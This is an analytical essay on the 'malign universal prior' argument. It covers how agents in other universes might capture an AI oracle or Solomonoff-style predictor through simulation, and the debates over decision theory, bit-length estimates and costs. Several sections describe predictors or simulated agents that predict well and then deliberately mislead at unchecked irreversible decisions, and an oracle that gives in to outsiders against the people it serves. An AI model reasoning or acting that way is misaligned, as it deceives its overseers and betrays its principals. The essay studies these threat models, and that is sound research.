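The original oracle's answer can depend on what the simulators in these stories do, even though they never interact with it. If civilisations elsewhere did not run rewarding simulations, a sufficiently well-informed oracle would know this and recommend war.

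The oracle's decision depends on the simulators only if its beliefs about them are accurate. A superstitious oracle might believe in simulators that did not exist and give in to the aliens. Its reasoning would be much the same, but nobody would have influenced it. The more crudely a target guesses at what goes on in other universes, the less its decision depends on whether anybody is running simulations.

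A target is also likely to estimate what civilisations do in general, and one civilisation's decision to join in will hardly change that estimate. Whether that civilisation still sees a reason to use resources on joining in depends on how it thinks a rational agent should choose.

Causal decision theory, which led Lewis to favour taking both boxes, counts only what an act causes. It gives a civilisation no reason to run the simulations, since they would cause nothing in the original's universe. A commenter on Wyeth's post remarks that agents who follow this theory do not try to influence others acausally but can still be influenced themselves. If such an agent thinks it is probably in a simulation, it thinks its answer will probably cause the reward, so anthropic capture works on it. But if the target believed that every civilisation able to run the simulations followed causal decision theory,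 it would have little reason to expect capture.

There is an exception if the oracle predicts what a civilisation will do by simulating it in detail. The members of that civilisation then face Elga's problem, because they can't tell whether they are the real civilisation or the simulated one. If they are simulated, their decision causes the oracle's prediction and therefore its answer. A causal decision theorist who cared about the oracle's universe would then have an ordinary reason to act. But this requires a target powerful enough to simulate whole civilisations, and most versions of the argument assume that the simulators have far more computing power than the target.

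Evidential decision theory gives a civilisation more reason to run the simulations. Its decision to run them is evidence that others who reason alike will do the same, and that accurate oracles expect them to. But this evidence is useful only while the civilisation does not know what the original oracle did. To copy the oracle faithfully, it may have simulated the oracle's universe up to the moment of decision, and it could easily run that simulation slightly longer to see the original's answer. Once it knows that the original gave in, rewarding the copies is no longer evidence of anything it cares about, so it will prefer to save the resources. An oracle that foresaw this would not have given in. To influence such an oracle, the civilisation would have to commit itself to rewarding the copies before it looked at the answer.

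Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, gives the simulators the strongest reason. Under this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output with the best results, counting its effects on everything that depends on that function. An accurate prediction of the agent is one of those things. A civilisation that followed this theory would still provide the rewards even after seeing the oracle's answer, provided that it valued the concession more than the resources they required. It would reason that if its function had produced a refusal, the oracle would have predicted that and recommended war.

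That verdict relies on a claim about what would have been true if a fixed mathematical function had given a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of such claims. The verdict is easiest to accept when the oracle has worked through the civilisation's reasoning in detail. If the oracle has only estimated how advanced civilisations tend to behave, it is much less clear that its answer depends on this civilisation's function.

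### Trade and cooperation without simulations

Some commenters on Wyeth's post describe the simulators' scheme as a form of acausal trade, the exchange of favours between isolated agents who predict each other. One calls it the simplest kind. The target does what the simulators want in its own universe, and they reward copies of the target in theirs. Someone objects in reply that believing you may be in a simulation is not the same as making a trade.

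Anthropic capture differs from trade in what the target believes and wants. Suppose a target knows it is in base reality, cares what happens to its copies, and gives up some territory so that the simulators will treat them well. This is a trade, because both sides get something they value. Matolcsi's oracle, by contrast, gives in because it thinks it is one of the copies. If it is the original, it has misjudged its position, and the people it serves get nothing in return. A trade also doesn't require copies that the target might mistake itself for, as anthropic capture does. The parties only need to be able to predict each other, which they might do by general reasoning, without simulating anyone.

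Oesterheld's cooperation between similar reasoners requires even less. He illustrates it with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the others do, but they get $5 each if they all defect and $38 each if they all cooperate. The organiser has told them that he chose them because they think alike about problems like this one, so a player can treat her own choice as evidence about the others' choices. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff for her if each of the other 19 is more likely to cooperate when she does, by more than about 13 percentage points, since 0.13 × 19 × $2 is roughly the $5 she gives up.

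Agents in different universes could be in the same position. In one of Oesterheld's examples, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a universe with hardly any left. She could reduce it slightly further, or do a great deal of good by the standards of people elsewhere who value happiness, art and science. Another agent, who values art and interesting things, lives in a universe that has plenty of both but also a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If the two think alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too, without having to simulate the other or doubt which universe she is in.

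An agent elsewhere could hope to affect our universe in this way by promoting values like ours in its own. It would still need to reject causal decision theory, since its actions cause nothing here. Oesterheld argues that it should benefit other cooperators even when they can do nothing for it, because its decision may be correlated with those of agents who can. This kind of cooperation requires somebody here to reason much as the agent does. The simulators, by contrast, could reason quite differently from Matolcsi's oracle and still capture it, as long as it expected them to reward the answer they wanted.

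## Whether the influence can be aimed

Shimi complained that anyone who tries to change another universe through a probability distribution is acting on a place they know almost nothing about. Agents who work through the universal prior might not know what the target is like or what it will do with a prediction. They also might not know how their own universe produces the output that counts towards that prediction. With enough computing power they could learn about the target, but they may still learn nothing about their own output.

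### What the agents have to know

The universal prior's sum excludes any program that gets even one bit of the observed data wrong. If the target has collected a million bytes from a camera, agents who want to steer it must reproduce all eight million bits before they can add one of their own. They need a simulation of the target's universe accurate enough to give every pixel, from which they could also learn who is consulting the prediction and what depends on it. They could then run the simulation forward under each possible answer and compare the results. Agents who knew as little about us as Shimi imagined would get the data wrong and have no influence.

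Some of the data may come from random events that no simulation can predict. The agents' program then needs extra bits to specify how those events turned out, but the ordinary program for the camera needs the same bits, so the difference in length between the two programs stays the same.

One commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thought the agents would still be "blindly mischievous". Many people in different universes might consult a prior that includes the agents' universe, each asking a different question, so an output bit that helped the agents in one place might harm them in another. Xu replied that the agents can work out which situations involve important decisions. If a hundred such situations compete for the same output, the agents can choose one at random, since a hundredth of the available resources is better than nothing.

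The agents must also choose when to stop predicting accurately. If they mislead the target about something trivial and the target then sees what happens, the target will rule out their program before the important decision. A program can therefore make only one false prediction that the target later checks, although a civilisation that controlled several output channels could save each one for a different decision.

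Channels are harder to choose than targets, because agents want a channel that is short to describe and that they can also control. Xu gives the example of a program that computes everything in our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron, but it takes many bits to specify iron, the Moon and the date, so this program would have hardly any weight. Xu suggests that inhabitants of the Game of Life might take over the area around the cells that were alive at the start, because those cells are easier to describe than others.

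The agents may be unable to control the simplest channels. A rule that reads a cell from the first moment of the universe will output a lot of rubbish before anyone evolves to control the cell. Xu credits Christiano with replying that the ordinary program has a similar problem, because it must wait to start reading until someone switches on the camera. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a late start need not make a program much longer. Another rule might read a cell at every time step, faster than anyone could work out what to write. The agents could prepare the whole message in advance and play it back, but if no machine in their universe can change a cell that quickly, they will need a channel that takes more bits to describe.

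### Xu's numbers

Xu starts from the Game of Life to estimate a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with such agents. The shortest version of the rules he found takes 6 bytes, and a friend told him that only about 4 of these were real information. He adds 8 bytes for the starting pattern, assuming that a pattern leading to intelligent life would fit into a square of 8 by 8 cells, and 2 bytes for the output channel, for a total of about 16 bytes.

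As evidence for the starting pattern, Xu cites a pattern of only 10 cells that can grow forever and a pattern of 12 cells that can copy itself in a variant of the game. Growth and copying are much less than evolution requires, and nobody knows whether any of the patterns that fit into his square would lead to life.

Another commenter objected that the agents' program has to compete with the best ordinary explanation of the data, which may be far shorter than the million bytes Xu assumes. Xu answered that a million bytes was already his figure for the shortest program. He doesn't derive that figure, and if the ordinary explanation took only 500 bytes, agents at the upper end of his range could not compete with it.

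His other estimate is of how much the agents gain by being selective. A civilisation's program has a fixed weight, which it must divide among all the data sequences it imitates. If there are about a trillion possible targets and the civilisation imitates them all equally, each one's share is 40 bits smaller than the whole. Imitating only one in a million of them reduces that difference to 20 bits.

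Xu thinks the agents would ignore any target whose programming language makes their universe long to describe, because they would have little influence there. He guesses, but is not sure, that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, which lets the agents give each of those a million to a billion times as much weight. Ignoring unimportant decisions might add another factor of a thousand, so the total gain would be roughly 30 to 40 bits. This gain is sometimes called the anthropic update. Christiano has made a similar point about data in general. If only one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, agents who choose among those need about 50 fewer bits than a program that must pick from all strings.

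On Xu's own figures, though, any given civilisation will almost certainly ignore a randomly chosen target. The target is in danger only if some other civilisation's universe happens to have a short description in the target's language.

### What the inhabitants cannot see

Agents who look for a channel that is short to describe are guessing, because they can't check which channel their program uses. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, raised this objection in a discussion with Christiano in 2021. He pictured the program as a Turing machine that computes the universe on its work tapes and writes its output on a separate tape that it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so two machines could compute exactly the same universe and produce completely different outputs. The inhabitants would observe the same things either way.

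Cohen's example is a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That allows 3^80 combinations, or about 10^38, and the inhabitants have no reason to favour any of them. Intelligence doesn't help, because the inhabitants have no evidence to reason from. An enormous beacon would be no more likely to affect the output just because they find it conspicuous. For every machine that writes a 1 at some point, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0 there instead, so in this set-up Xu was wrong to assume that a channel which reports a cell directly is simpler than one which reverses it.

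Christiano agreed that the inhabitants cannot know their channel, but thought they could try a great many at once. They could encode the same message in high-energy photons, star-sized clumps of matter, particle collisions that never happen naturally, and huge numbers of cameras. Each would reach the output of some small fraction of the programs that compute their universe.

He then compared that fraction with the chance that a program reads the target's camera. Its builders gave no thought to output channels. If their universe ran on the Game of Life, the camera's record might be a scatter of cells that made up the magnetised patches on a moving hard drive, and a program would need many extra instructions to find and decode it. Christiano was confident that far more programs would read something built to be easy to read than the camera's record. The main counterargument he saw was that the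 camera exists earlier, in a universe with less going on, so a rule that looks for anything interesting would have less to search through, but he thought this effect was tiny.

Cohen also argued that most programs would begin producing output long before life evolved. If such a program's output still matched somebody's data, inhabitants who interfered would be more likely to spoil the match than to exploit it. Christiano replied that he meant programs that have not yet begun their output, just as a program that reads a camera outputs nothing until the camera exists.

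The two of them also discussed what happens when the agents guess wrong. Suppose the target's data so far are 010…011, and the agents want it to expect a 1 next. They send out the same data followed by a 1, using one frequency of light for each 1 and another for each 0. If their program reads the frequencies the other way round, its output begins 101…100. This doesn't match the target's data, so the program drops out of the sum and the target never receives the opposite of the intended message.

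This answers part of Shimi's worry, because agents who don't know their output channel are still more likely to help their goals than to hurt them, though their expected influence may be very small. They are like someone who posts the same letter to thousands of addresses, most of which don't exist.

Cohen later accepted that he had overstated his case a little. If the inhabitants write out a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere, their program's output becomes slightly more likely to contain it. He still thought this gave them extremely limited and imprecise control.

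### Ninety-six bits against thirty

Cohen's second argument was that a program can have the advantage of the anthropic update without containing any agents. It could search through universes for data that matter to important decision-makers, then output one of those sequences with its natural continuation. Such a program would never mislead anyone. It would need about as many further bits as the agents' program to single out one camera from all the important data, so those bits cancel when the two programs are compared. Cohen estimated the remaining bits as follows.

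| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents arise | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they are ready | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly about an output they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They mislead the target at the chosen moment | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents' route | 96 bits | |
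| Direct program without agents | 30 bits | 18–100 |

The ranges show how far he expected his estimates to move if he thought about them for an hour, and he gave each range only a 50 per cent chance of being wide enough. On his central estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 70 billion billion times as much weight and the agents are irrelevant.

Christiano objected that Cohen had let one program search across universes but not the other. The other program could search for signals deliberately made to be found. It would not have to specify one universe, a late start and a lucky guess, and most of what it found would come from civilisations that had already decided to try this. Christiano thought it extremely likely that such a signal would be easier to describe than "an important decision-maker". Cohen agreed that the change would save a lot of bits. He lowered his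 estimate for the guess from 40 bits to 25, and tentatively thought that the two kinds of search would differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

These concessions matter more than the original totals. Suppose the direct program still takes 30 bits and the search for signals takes between 15 and 45. Adding 5 bits for the decision to mislead and up to 15 for the decision to take part brings the agents' route to between 20 and 65 bits, which is anywhere from 10 bits shorter than the direct program to 35 bits longer. The agents would either dominate the prediction or have no noticeable effect on it, and nobody can estimate the lengths of such programs well enough to say which.

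### Agents who cannot compute the prior

In 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether the agents could identify their targets. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the prior is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone using it. This makes it unclear what Xu and Christiano mean by agents searching for universes where people rely on it.

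If the targets use the exact prior, the agents cannot simulate them. If the targets use a computable approximation, the agents can simulate them, but it is not obvious that the agents have any influence on the approximation. An approximation that runs each program for a limited time might stop long before a civilisation evolved in any of them. And if the targets have to run the agents' universe while the agents run the targets' universe, each side seems to need a faster computer than the other.

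The agents and the target can get around the second problem because neither has to run the other in full. The agents can stop their simulation when the target consults its prior. The target can sometimes work out what a program would do without running it, as a mathematician knows that the first trillion odd numbers add up to a trillion squared without adding them. Christiano told Cohen that he had this case in mind. In it, some system reasons about what the prior is like and bases its decisions on its best guess, and nobody runs all the programs.

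This reply saves the argument but makes the influence less precise. A target that cannot run the agents' universe cannot read the message they have written there. It can only estimate what agents of that general kind would want, so the agents can steer it only as well as it can guess their wishes, however exactly they match its data. They would then be relying on much the same reasoning as the simulators in the story of the oracle. Precise steering requires a target with nearly unlimited computing power. Xu says that the problem may not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute.

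In 2025, commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discussed a computable version of the prior, which includes only programs up to a certain length and limits how long each can run. One commenter favoured this version because it keeps a similar guarantee to the original's that the total error stays small. Another replied that the time limit would usually exclude any program that computed our whole universe, because simulating our universe is a very inefficient way to produce a few camera images. The most successful programs would be efficient predictors that nobody had designed, and one of those might have goals of its own. If so, the time limit would prevent manipulation by distant civilisations but leave the target exposed to a similar kind of manipulation by the predictor.

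### Whether more data would remove them

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the agents cannot keep their influence for long. He relied on the guarantee that makes the universal prior predict computable worlds so well. If the agents predict inaccurately, they lose weight to programs that predict accurately, so in the long run they cannot steer anybody.

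If a forecaster gives probability p to what actually happens, we can score the error as log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Suppose the ordinary program for the data is 300 bits long and predicts every bit correctly. The prior's total error over all time then cannot exceed 300 bits. So it can make at most 30 errors as large as giving a probability of one in a thousand to what actually happens, however long it runs and whatever agents it contains.

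Thirty mistakes can still do great harm, and the guarantee doesn't limit when they occur. Christiano replied that the agents can behave perfectly until they recognise an important decision on which the target will get no feedback. An error that nobody checks doesn't count towards the 300 bits. For example, if the target asks what would happen under two policies and then adopts one, it never finds out whether the forecast for the other was right. Christiano accepted that the agents would not matter much if the target got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from its mistakes.

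Wentworth thought the timing of feedback was less important than whether anybody could recognise a right answer. If people can tell which decision is correct in a certain kind of case, they can train the system on such cases beforehand and eliminate the agents who would have misled it. Christiano answered that they would also have to find the relevant cases in advance, because otherwise the first one they came across might ruin them.

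The commenters in 2025 had much the same disagreement. One argued that the limit on total error rules out programs with goals. The other pointed out that such programs can predict very well on average and choose when to make each deliberate mistake, and said he might pay $400 for a post explaining how the limit excluded them. The arithmetic supports the second commenter, because a limit on total error prevents frequent manipulation but doesn't protect a target that makes a single irreversible decision.

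Wentworth also pointed out that the guarantee applies only to computable worlds, so it fails when the world contains the uncomputable predictor and responds to its predictions. The reply about feedback does not answer this. He concluded that the prior is dangerous only in certain environments, and expected the problem to disappear once theorists understood how to reason about a world that includes the reasoner. Christiano did not see how that would help, since the agents could still wait for a decision without feedback. But he also thought the problem unlikely to be very important in practice, because it arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents it is reasoning about, which its designers would want to avoid anyway.

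### Hypotheses centred on one observer

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to blame the universal prior. Her review of Xu's essay tells a story about a highly intelligent being that wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, which are simple and need no simulators to explain them, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not one of the wizards or some water in the sea. It then works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one from the point of view of the being on whom everything depends. This explains its position, so it starts doing what the simulators want.

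The being goes wrong because it judges theories by how well they predict its own observations. Such a theory has to describe a universe and add a *bridge rule*, which specifies whose observations in that universe the theory predicts. Suppose the laws of the wizards' world take 200 bits and the bridge rule takes 300, so the ordinary theory takes 500. Suppose also that describing the simulators' universe and its output channel takes 250 bits, and picking this being from the short list of those worth influencing takes 100. The theory with the simulators then takes 350 bits, 150 fewer than the ordinary one. If theories had to describe only the universe, the ordinary one would take 200 bits and the one with the simulators at least 250, so the being would favor the ordinary theory.

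Kosoy has developed an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the universe without a bridge rule. She claims only that it takes away the simulators' astronomical advantage, not that it removes them completely. A simulation hypothesis might still win if it explained something about physics that nothing else could, such as the exact value of a constant, but she would count that as genuine evidence for a simulation.

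Christiano agreed that this takes away one of the agents' advantages, but doubted that it solves the problem, because the agents can still gain by concentrating on the decisions they care about. Kosoy hoped that a system could protect itself by refusing to act when the hypotheses it takes seriously disagree. Christiano replied that this works only if the ordinary hypothesis is among them, which he took to mean within about 30 bits of the agents' hypothesis. Otherwise the system assigns the agents' hypothesis a probability of more than 99.9999999 per cent and detects no disagreement.

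Another participant in the discussion could not imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any argument about simulators, because they would always have some doubt about whether this was a sensible way to think. Kosoy put this down to our ignorance of the subject, and said that a theory that predicted the constants of nature would be much more convincing. That seems right, but the doubt is reasonable until someone has such a theory.

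Her story also shows why the agents can aim at some observers more easily than others. The summoned being believes in the simulators because of its own importance. The milkmaid has much less reason to believe in them, since nobody would gain much by simulating her. The two could therefore disagree, as the oracle and the farmer did. Kosoy suspects that such observers would come to agree under her alternative, but she has not proved it.

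## Whether the attempt is worth its cost

An agent that values our universe and has some means of influencing it must still give something up to try. The computers it uses to look for important decisions elsewhere could be running happy lives at home, or serving whatever else it wants. The attempt is worth making if

p × w × V > H.

Here p is the chance that the attempt changes the target's decision, and w is the weight of the target's universe compared with the agent's own. V is the value of the change, and H is the value of what the same resources would achieve in the agent's own universe.

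p covers only the cases where the attempt makes a difference to the target's decision, because the others would have turned out the same without it. An agent that follows causal decision theory will normally set p at zero for an isolated universe. V is an average over all the ways the new decision might turn out, including the bad ones, so it shrinks towards zero if the agent can't tell which decision it should want.

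### Malaria nets and other universes

Xu told Shimi that direct and indirect influence differ only in things like expected value. The inequality supports this, since extra steps between an act and its result matter only if they lower p. The table uses invented figures to compare a donor who buys malaria nets with agents who try to influence another universe.

| Term | Malaria nets | Attempt on another universe |
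|---|---|---|
| Chance of making the difference (p) | 80% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Weight of the place affected (w) | 1 | 2^(−30), about 1 in a billion |
| Value of the change (V) | 1 life | 10^20 lives |
| Product | 0.8 lives | about 93,000 lives |
| Same resources used at home (H) | 0.01 lives | 1,000,000 lives |

The donor should buy the nets, because the same money would do much less good in the donor's own town. That holds even if the donor's estimate of what nets achieve is wrong by a factor of two or three. The agents' decision is more sensitive to error. With a 30-bit difference between the description lengths of the two universes, they should not make the attempt, because it does less than a tenth as much good as their computers could do at home. If the difference is 26 bits, the attempt is worth about 1.5 million lives and they should go ahead.

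Uncertainty about the size of the benefit, unlike uncertainty about whether there is one, can make an attempt look better. Suppose the agents know the length of their own program but think the gap is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 50 bits. The average weight is then about 1 in 3,000, and the attempt has an expected value of about 33 billion lives. Nearly all of this comes from the 10-bit case. An agent that maximises expected value will make the attempt, even though it would have done better not to in the other two cases.

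The donor can also test the nets in one village before paying for more. Without feedback from the other universe, an agent can't use a small trial to limit its losses and has to judge the whole project by its first estimates.

### What the search costs

In an exchange that followed X4vier's June 2018 post *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*, a critic of Christiano's argument pointed out that the agents have to do much more than predict one sequence of bits. They must simulate all kinds of universes to learn which ones they care about and where people use the prior to make major decisions. They may also have to simulate their own universe to find a good output channel. In return they get a small influence over somebody's beliefs, and they may have to share that influence with competitors. The critic thought they might prefer to use the computing power for something else,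 such as happy copies of themselves.

Veedrac, a commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argued more generally that the most efficient use of computing power is almost always to bring about what you want directly, and that "by the time you can interfere with Solomonoff, you have better options." This is a claim about H. An agent that can search a great many universes can also do a great deal at home, so the value of what it gives up grows with its power to influence us.

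Xu had anticipated this kind of objection. He accepted that some civilisations might not bother because of the resources required, but called the search "a relatively fixed cost" because a civilisation has to work out only once how others use the prior, and can then apply the results to a great many universes. Christiano likewise said that the agents could do the necessary computations once and broadcast the results through many channels.

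To see how far this helps, suppose the search takes F units of computing power, each target takes a further c units, and each target brings an expected gain of g. If a unit of computing power does h units of good at home, influencing n targets is worthwhile when

n × g > h × (F + n × c).

If a search costs a million units and c and h both equal 1, agents with a g of 3 gain overall once they have more than 500,000 targets. Having more targets lowers the search cost per target, but if g is 0.5, the agents lose on every target, so no number of targets can make the attempt worthwhile.

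The gain per target is also unlikely to stay the same. Veedrac argued that agents who try to interfere with as many worlds as possible will run out of room. One form of this problem is that a civilisation must divide its program's fixed weight among its targets. Suppose that by concentrating on a single target it would have 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary explanation. If it divides its efforts equally among n similar targets, its share of each target's confidence is 1,000/(1,000 + n), and its total influence is

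n × 1,000/(1,000 + n).

The civilisation's total influence is equivalent to full control of 0.999 decisions with one target, 500 with a thousand, and 999 with a million. It never reaches 1,000, however many targets the civilisation adds. If full control of a decision is worth 3 units, the civilisation gains less than 3,000 units, far less than the million it spent on the search. To break even, it would need to start with an advantage of nearly two million to one, or about 21 bits.

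Xu mentions that the return could grow if beings who gain control of one universe use it to influence others, and then use those to influence still more. He thinks the effect might be quite strong, but that it might also amount to nothing, because complexity reduces weight so steeply that an extra universe may add little.

### Exact histories and large universes

In the 2018 exchange, Christiano admitted that the question of how many resources the attempt would take was a little complicated and that he had not argued for his view in his original post. He expected the search to be easy enough. He worried more that in some cases the agents could predict the target's data well only by simulating its history exactly, which might take a great deal of computation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* raises the same difficulty, since the agents need a very precise simulation to influence a civilisation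 whose use of the prior depends on precise historical details.

Christiano thought this might make the actual universal prior harmless once someone had conditioned it on real data. He did not think it would protect an AI that merely tried to reason about the prior, because the AI would be no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulation was historically exact. Such an AI takes fewer resources to influence, since a rough simulation may be enough, but p is lower because the AI can only guess what the simulators are doing.

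The agents may not have to fully simulate everything they study. As someone wrote in reply to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nearly every problem can be solved by a range of methods, some far more efficient than others. But we can't infer from this how much computation a more efficient method would need.

The agents also have to send their message. Xu thinks this might take only very small regions of space, since a few simple channels may carry most of the available influence. Cohen expected much more disruption. He thought a program's output would probably depend on the most complicated features of its world, so controlling it would require inhabitants to make large changes to things people valued. If only one person in a thousand cared about the prior, that person couldn't work on it without affecting everyone else, and the other 999 probably wouldn't allow their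 society to be reshaped. Christiano answered that many of the possible channels would require almost no sacrifice to use, so the agents can use those and leave the rest alone.

Christiano and Xu also appeal to very large universes. Xu says that a civilisation with a lot of computing power might find it relatively easy to predict what happens in simpler universes. Christiano adds that small universes don't need to be able to simulate us, as long as some inhabitants of very big ones take an interest. If nine in ten civilisations find part of the work too hard, the weight of those who try falls by only about 3 bits. Christiano's critic eventually agreed with him.

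In a large universe, a civilisation can make the attempt with a smaller share of its computing power, but it may still give up just as many happy lives. A simulation that takes as much computing power as a million happy lives could mean a million fewer of them, whether the civilisation could support a billion such lives or a billion billion. Whether the extra resources make any difference depends on whether the civilisation still has a good use for that computing power at home.

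### A gamble with one chance in a hundred

In his 2021 story, Christiano suggests that the agents could sacrifice less by leaving the attempt to chance. They might make it with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise devote themselves entirely to other things. They would then lose log₂(100), or about 7, bits of weight. Christiano doubts that the agents would want to give up even those 7 bits, but the figure shows how small the sacrifice could be.

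Cohen replied that rational agents don't behave like this. If influencing other universes makes up 1 per cent of what they value, they have no reason to draw lots and then, one time in a hundred, act as though they valued nothing else. Similarly, a sensible person choosing between a sure reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 1 or nothing compares the two options, rather than flipping a coin to decide whether to believe that the uncertain reward will be 1. Cohen also said that a gamble reduces what you give up and what you gain together. If $100 is more than you will pay for a pair of shoes, a 1 per cent chance of buying them at that price costs you $1 on average, but you get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

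Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. If agents with a thousand-to-one advantage over the ordinary explanation have a 1 per cent chance of making the attempt, their advantage falls to ten to one, which still gives them 91 per cent of the target's confidence. Similarly, ticket inspectors may check only one train in a hundred, but passengers buy tickets on every train because they respond to the chance of an inspection.

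The next table shows when the gamble is worth taking. It assumes, purely for illustration, that complete influence over the target is worth 100 units to the agents and that a full attempt uses resources worth 1,000 units to them.

| Agents' advantage over the ordinary explanation | Probability of making the attempt | Share of the target's confidence | Average gain minus average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
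| 1,000 to 1 | 100% | 99.9% | −900 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1% | 90.9% | +81 |
| 1 to 1 | 100% | 50% | −950 |
| 1 to 1 | 1% | 1% | −9 |

With a large advantage, the gamble makes it worthwhile to attempt a project that would otherwise cost ten times the most it could gain. Cohen's comparison with the shoes is almost exactly right if the agents have no advantage, because in avoiding the cost they also give up nearly all their influence.

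The lottery is useful when the work can't be divided, such as a search that is worthless until it is complete. Agents who could gain influence a little at a time wouldn't need a lottery, because they could simply spend less. The lottery also has to be binding, because the agents it selects must spend 1,000 units on something worth at most 100 to them. Christiano recognises that agents must commit early enough for the target to reason about their policy, or be predictable in some other way.

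Cohen also had a broader objection, which the example of the ticket inspectors doesn't address. Wherever reasonable agents would not do what Christiano's argument requires, he says it takes only a few more bits to suppose they do it anyway. Cohen thought that, once all these exceptions were added up, the agents' ability to pursue their goals explained little or none of their behaviour. This objection is weaker the larger the agents' initial advantage is. But they can't use the same advantage twice. For example, the civilisation that could gain at most the equivalent of 1,000 decisions by spreading itself over many targets can gain at most 10 if it makes the attempt only 1 per cent of the time.

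### From low on the list to done

Xu expected beings who control most of their universe to eventually act on most of their priorities, including influencing other universes. Two hypothetical civilisations show what this prediction assumes. Each expects a unit of resources spent on influencing other universes to do 0.01 units of good by its own standards, after allowing for p and w.

The first civilisation wants its existing citizens to live well. It meets their most urgent needs first, so each further unit it spends does less good. Once it has spent x units at home, the next one does 1,000/x units of good. The second civilisation wants as many happy lives as possible, and every unit it spends at home does 1 unit of good, however many it has already spent.

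| Total resources | First civilisation spends on other universes | Second civilisation spends on other universes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 999,900,000 | 0 |

If anything, Xu's prediction understates how much the first civilisation would spend on other universes. Once it has spent 100,000 units at home, the next unit would do only 0.01 units of good there, so it spends everything after that on other universes. Its spending on them therefore rises from nothing when it is poor to almost its whole budget when it is rich. In practice it would stop short of that, because the returns on influence would decline too.

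The second civilisation never begins the attempt, because a unit of resources spent at home does a hundred times as much good as one spent on other universes, however rich the civilisation becomes. It would decide the same way even if the attempt used only a tiny fraction of its resources. In Christiano's story, the inhabitants spend "a billion billion years of effort" on their project and regard this as a tiny fraction of their energies. The second civilisation would compare that effort with the happy lives it could have supported instead.

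This creates a difficulty for benevolence as a motive. Agents who want as many happy lives as possible have the most to gain from a universe with a vast future population, but they can also keep creating happy lives at home until their resources run out. Agents who want existing people to be happy, but are indifferent to creating more, will run out of useful things to do at home much sooner. But they have less reason to care about 10^20 people who might come to exist in our universe, so V is far smaller for them.

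Agents who want to prevent suffering everywhere fit Xu's prediction better, because they can run out of suffering to prevent in their own universe while V remains enormous.

Some agents may also have resources that their main project can't use. A civilisation that makes paperclips might run out of iron long before it ran out of energy. If it couldn't turn energy into iron, it could use the leftover energy to simulate us without making fewer paperclips. For this sort of civilisation, H can be close to zero even though it would always want more paperclips.

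Finally, a civilisation might divide its resources among several aims without comparing what an extra unit would achieve for each. Its members may disagree about what is valuable, or one of them may be unsure, and giving each view a fixed share is a reasonable compromise. A 1 per cent share could then support an attempt to influence other universes, even if the other 99 per cent went to a project that never ended. Unlike Christiano's lottery, this doesn't require anyone to act at random.

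### Tiny chances of vast gains

In the comparison with malaria nets, the attempt came close to being worthwhile only because it might affect 10^20 lives. Its chance of success was one in a million, and many people think nobody should base decisions on such small chances, however much is at stake.

Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the worry. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over, eventually by using magic to give him an immense number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks this wildly unlikely, but however small a probability he gives it, the mugger can promise enough happiness to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Similarly, agents might try to influence another universe even though they think the attempt almost certain to fail, because they can imagine a universe in which success would be good enough to outweigh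 the low odds.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below about one in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 has roughly that chance of dying within the next day and ignores it. Any particular limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a rule of this kind would give Pascal a reason not to hand over his wallet.

To apply the rule about small probabilities, the agents have to know which of their numbers are probabilities. The chance of success, p, is a probability, but the weight w may not be. If w measures how much the agents care about our universe, or how real it is, the rule doesn't apply to w. If w measures how likely our universe is to be the real one, the agents should multiply it by p and apply the rule to the product. In the example the product is about one in 10^15, so agents who ignored chances below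 one in a billion would refuse to make the attempt. On the other two readings they would make it, if the inequality was otherwise satisfied.

Agents that ignore very small probabilities also have to decide what counts as a single gamble. Suppose an agent tries to influence a million targets, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success each time. It has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. It will make none of the attempts if it judges each one separately, but the chance of success is too large to ignore if it judges the policy as a whole.

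However, the attempts are not fully independent, because they all rely on the same assumptions, such as that the other universes exist and that the agent's decision makes a difference to targets who never interact with it. If one of these assumptions is false, all million attempts fail. The agents can pool the risks that differ from target to target, but not the risk of being wrong about the assumptions, so a rule about small probabilities would apply mainly to the probability that the assumptions are true. Under such a rule, an agent that gave them a combined probability of one in ten could go ahead, but an agent that gave them one in a billion would have to give up on all the targets.

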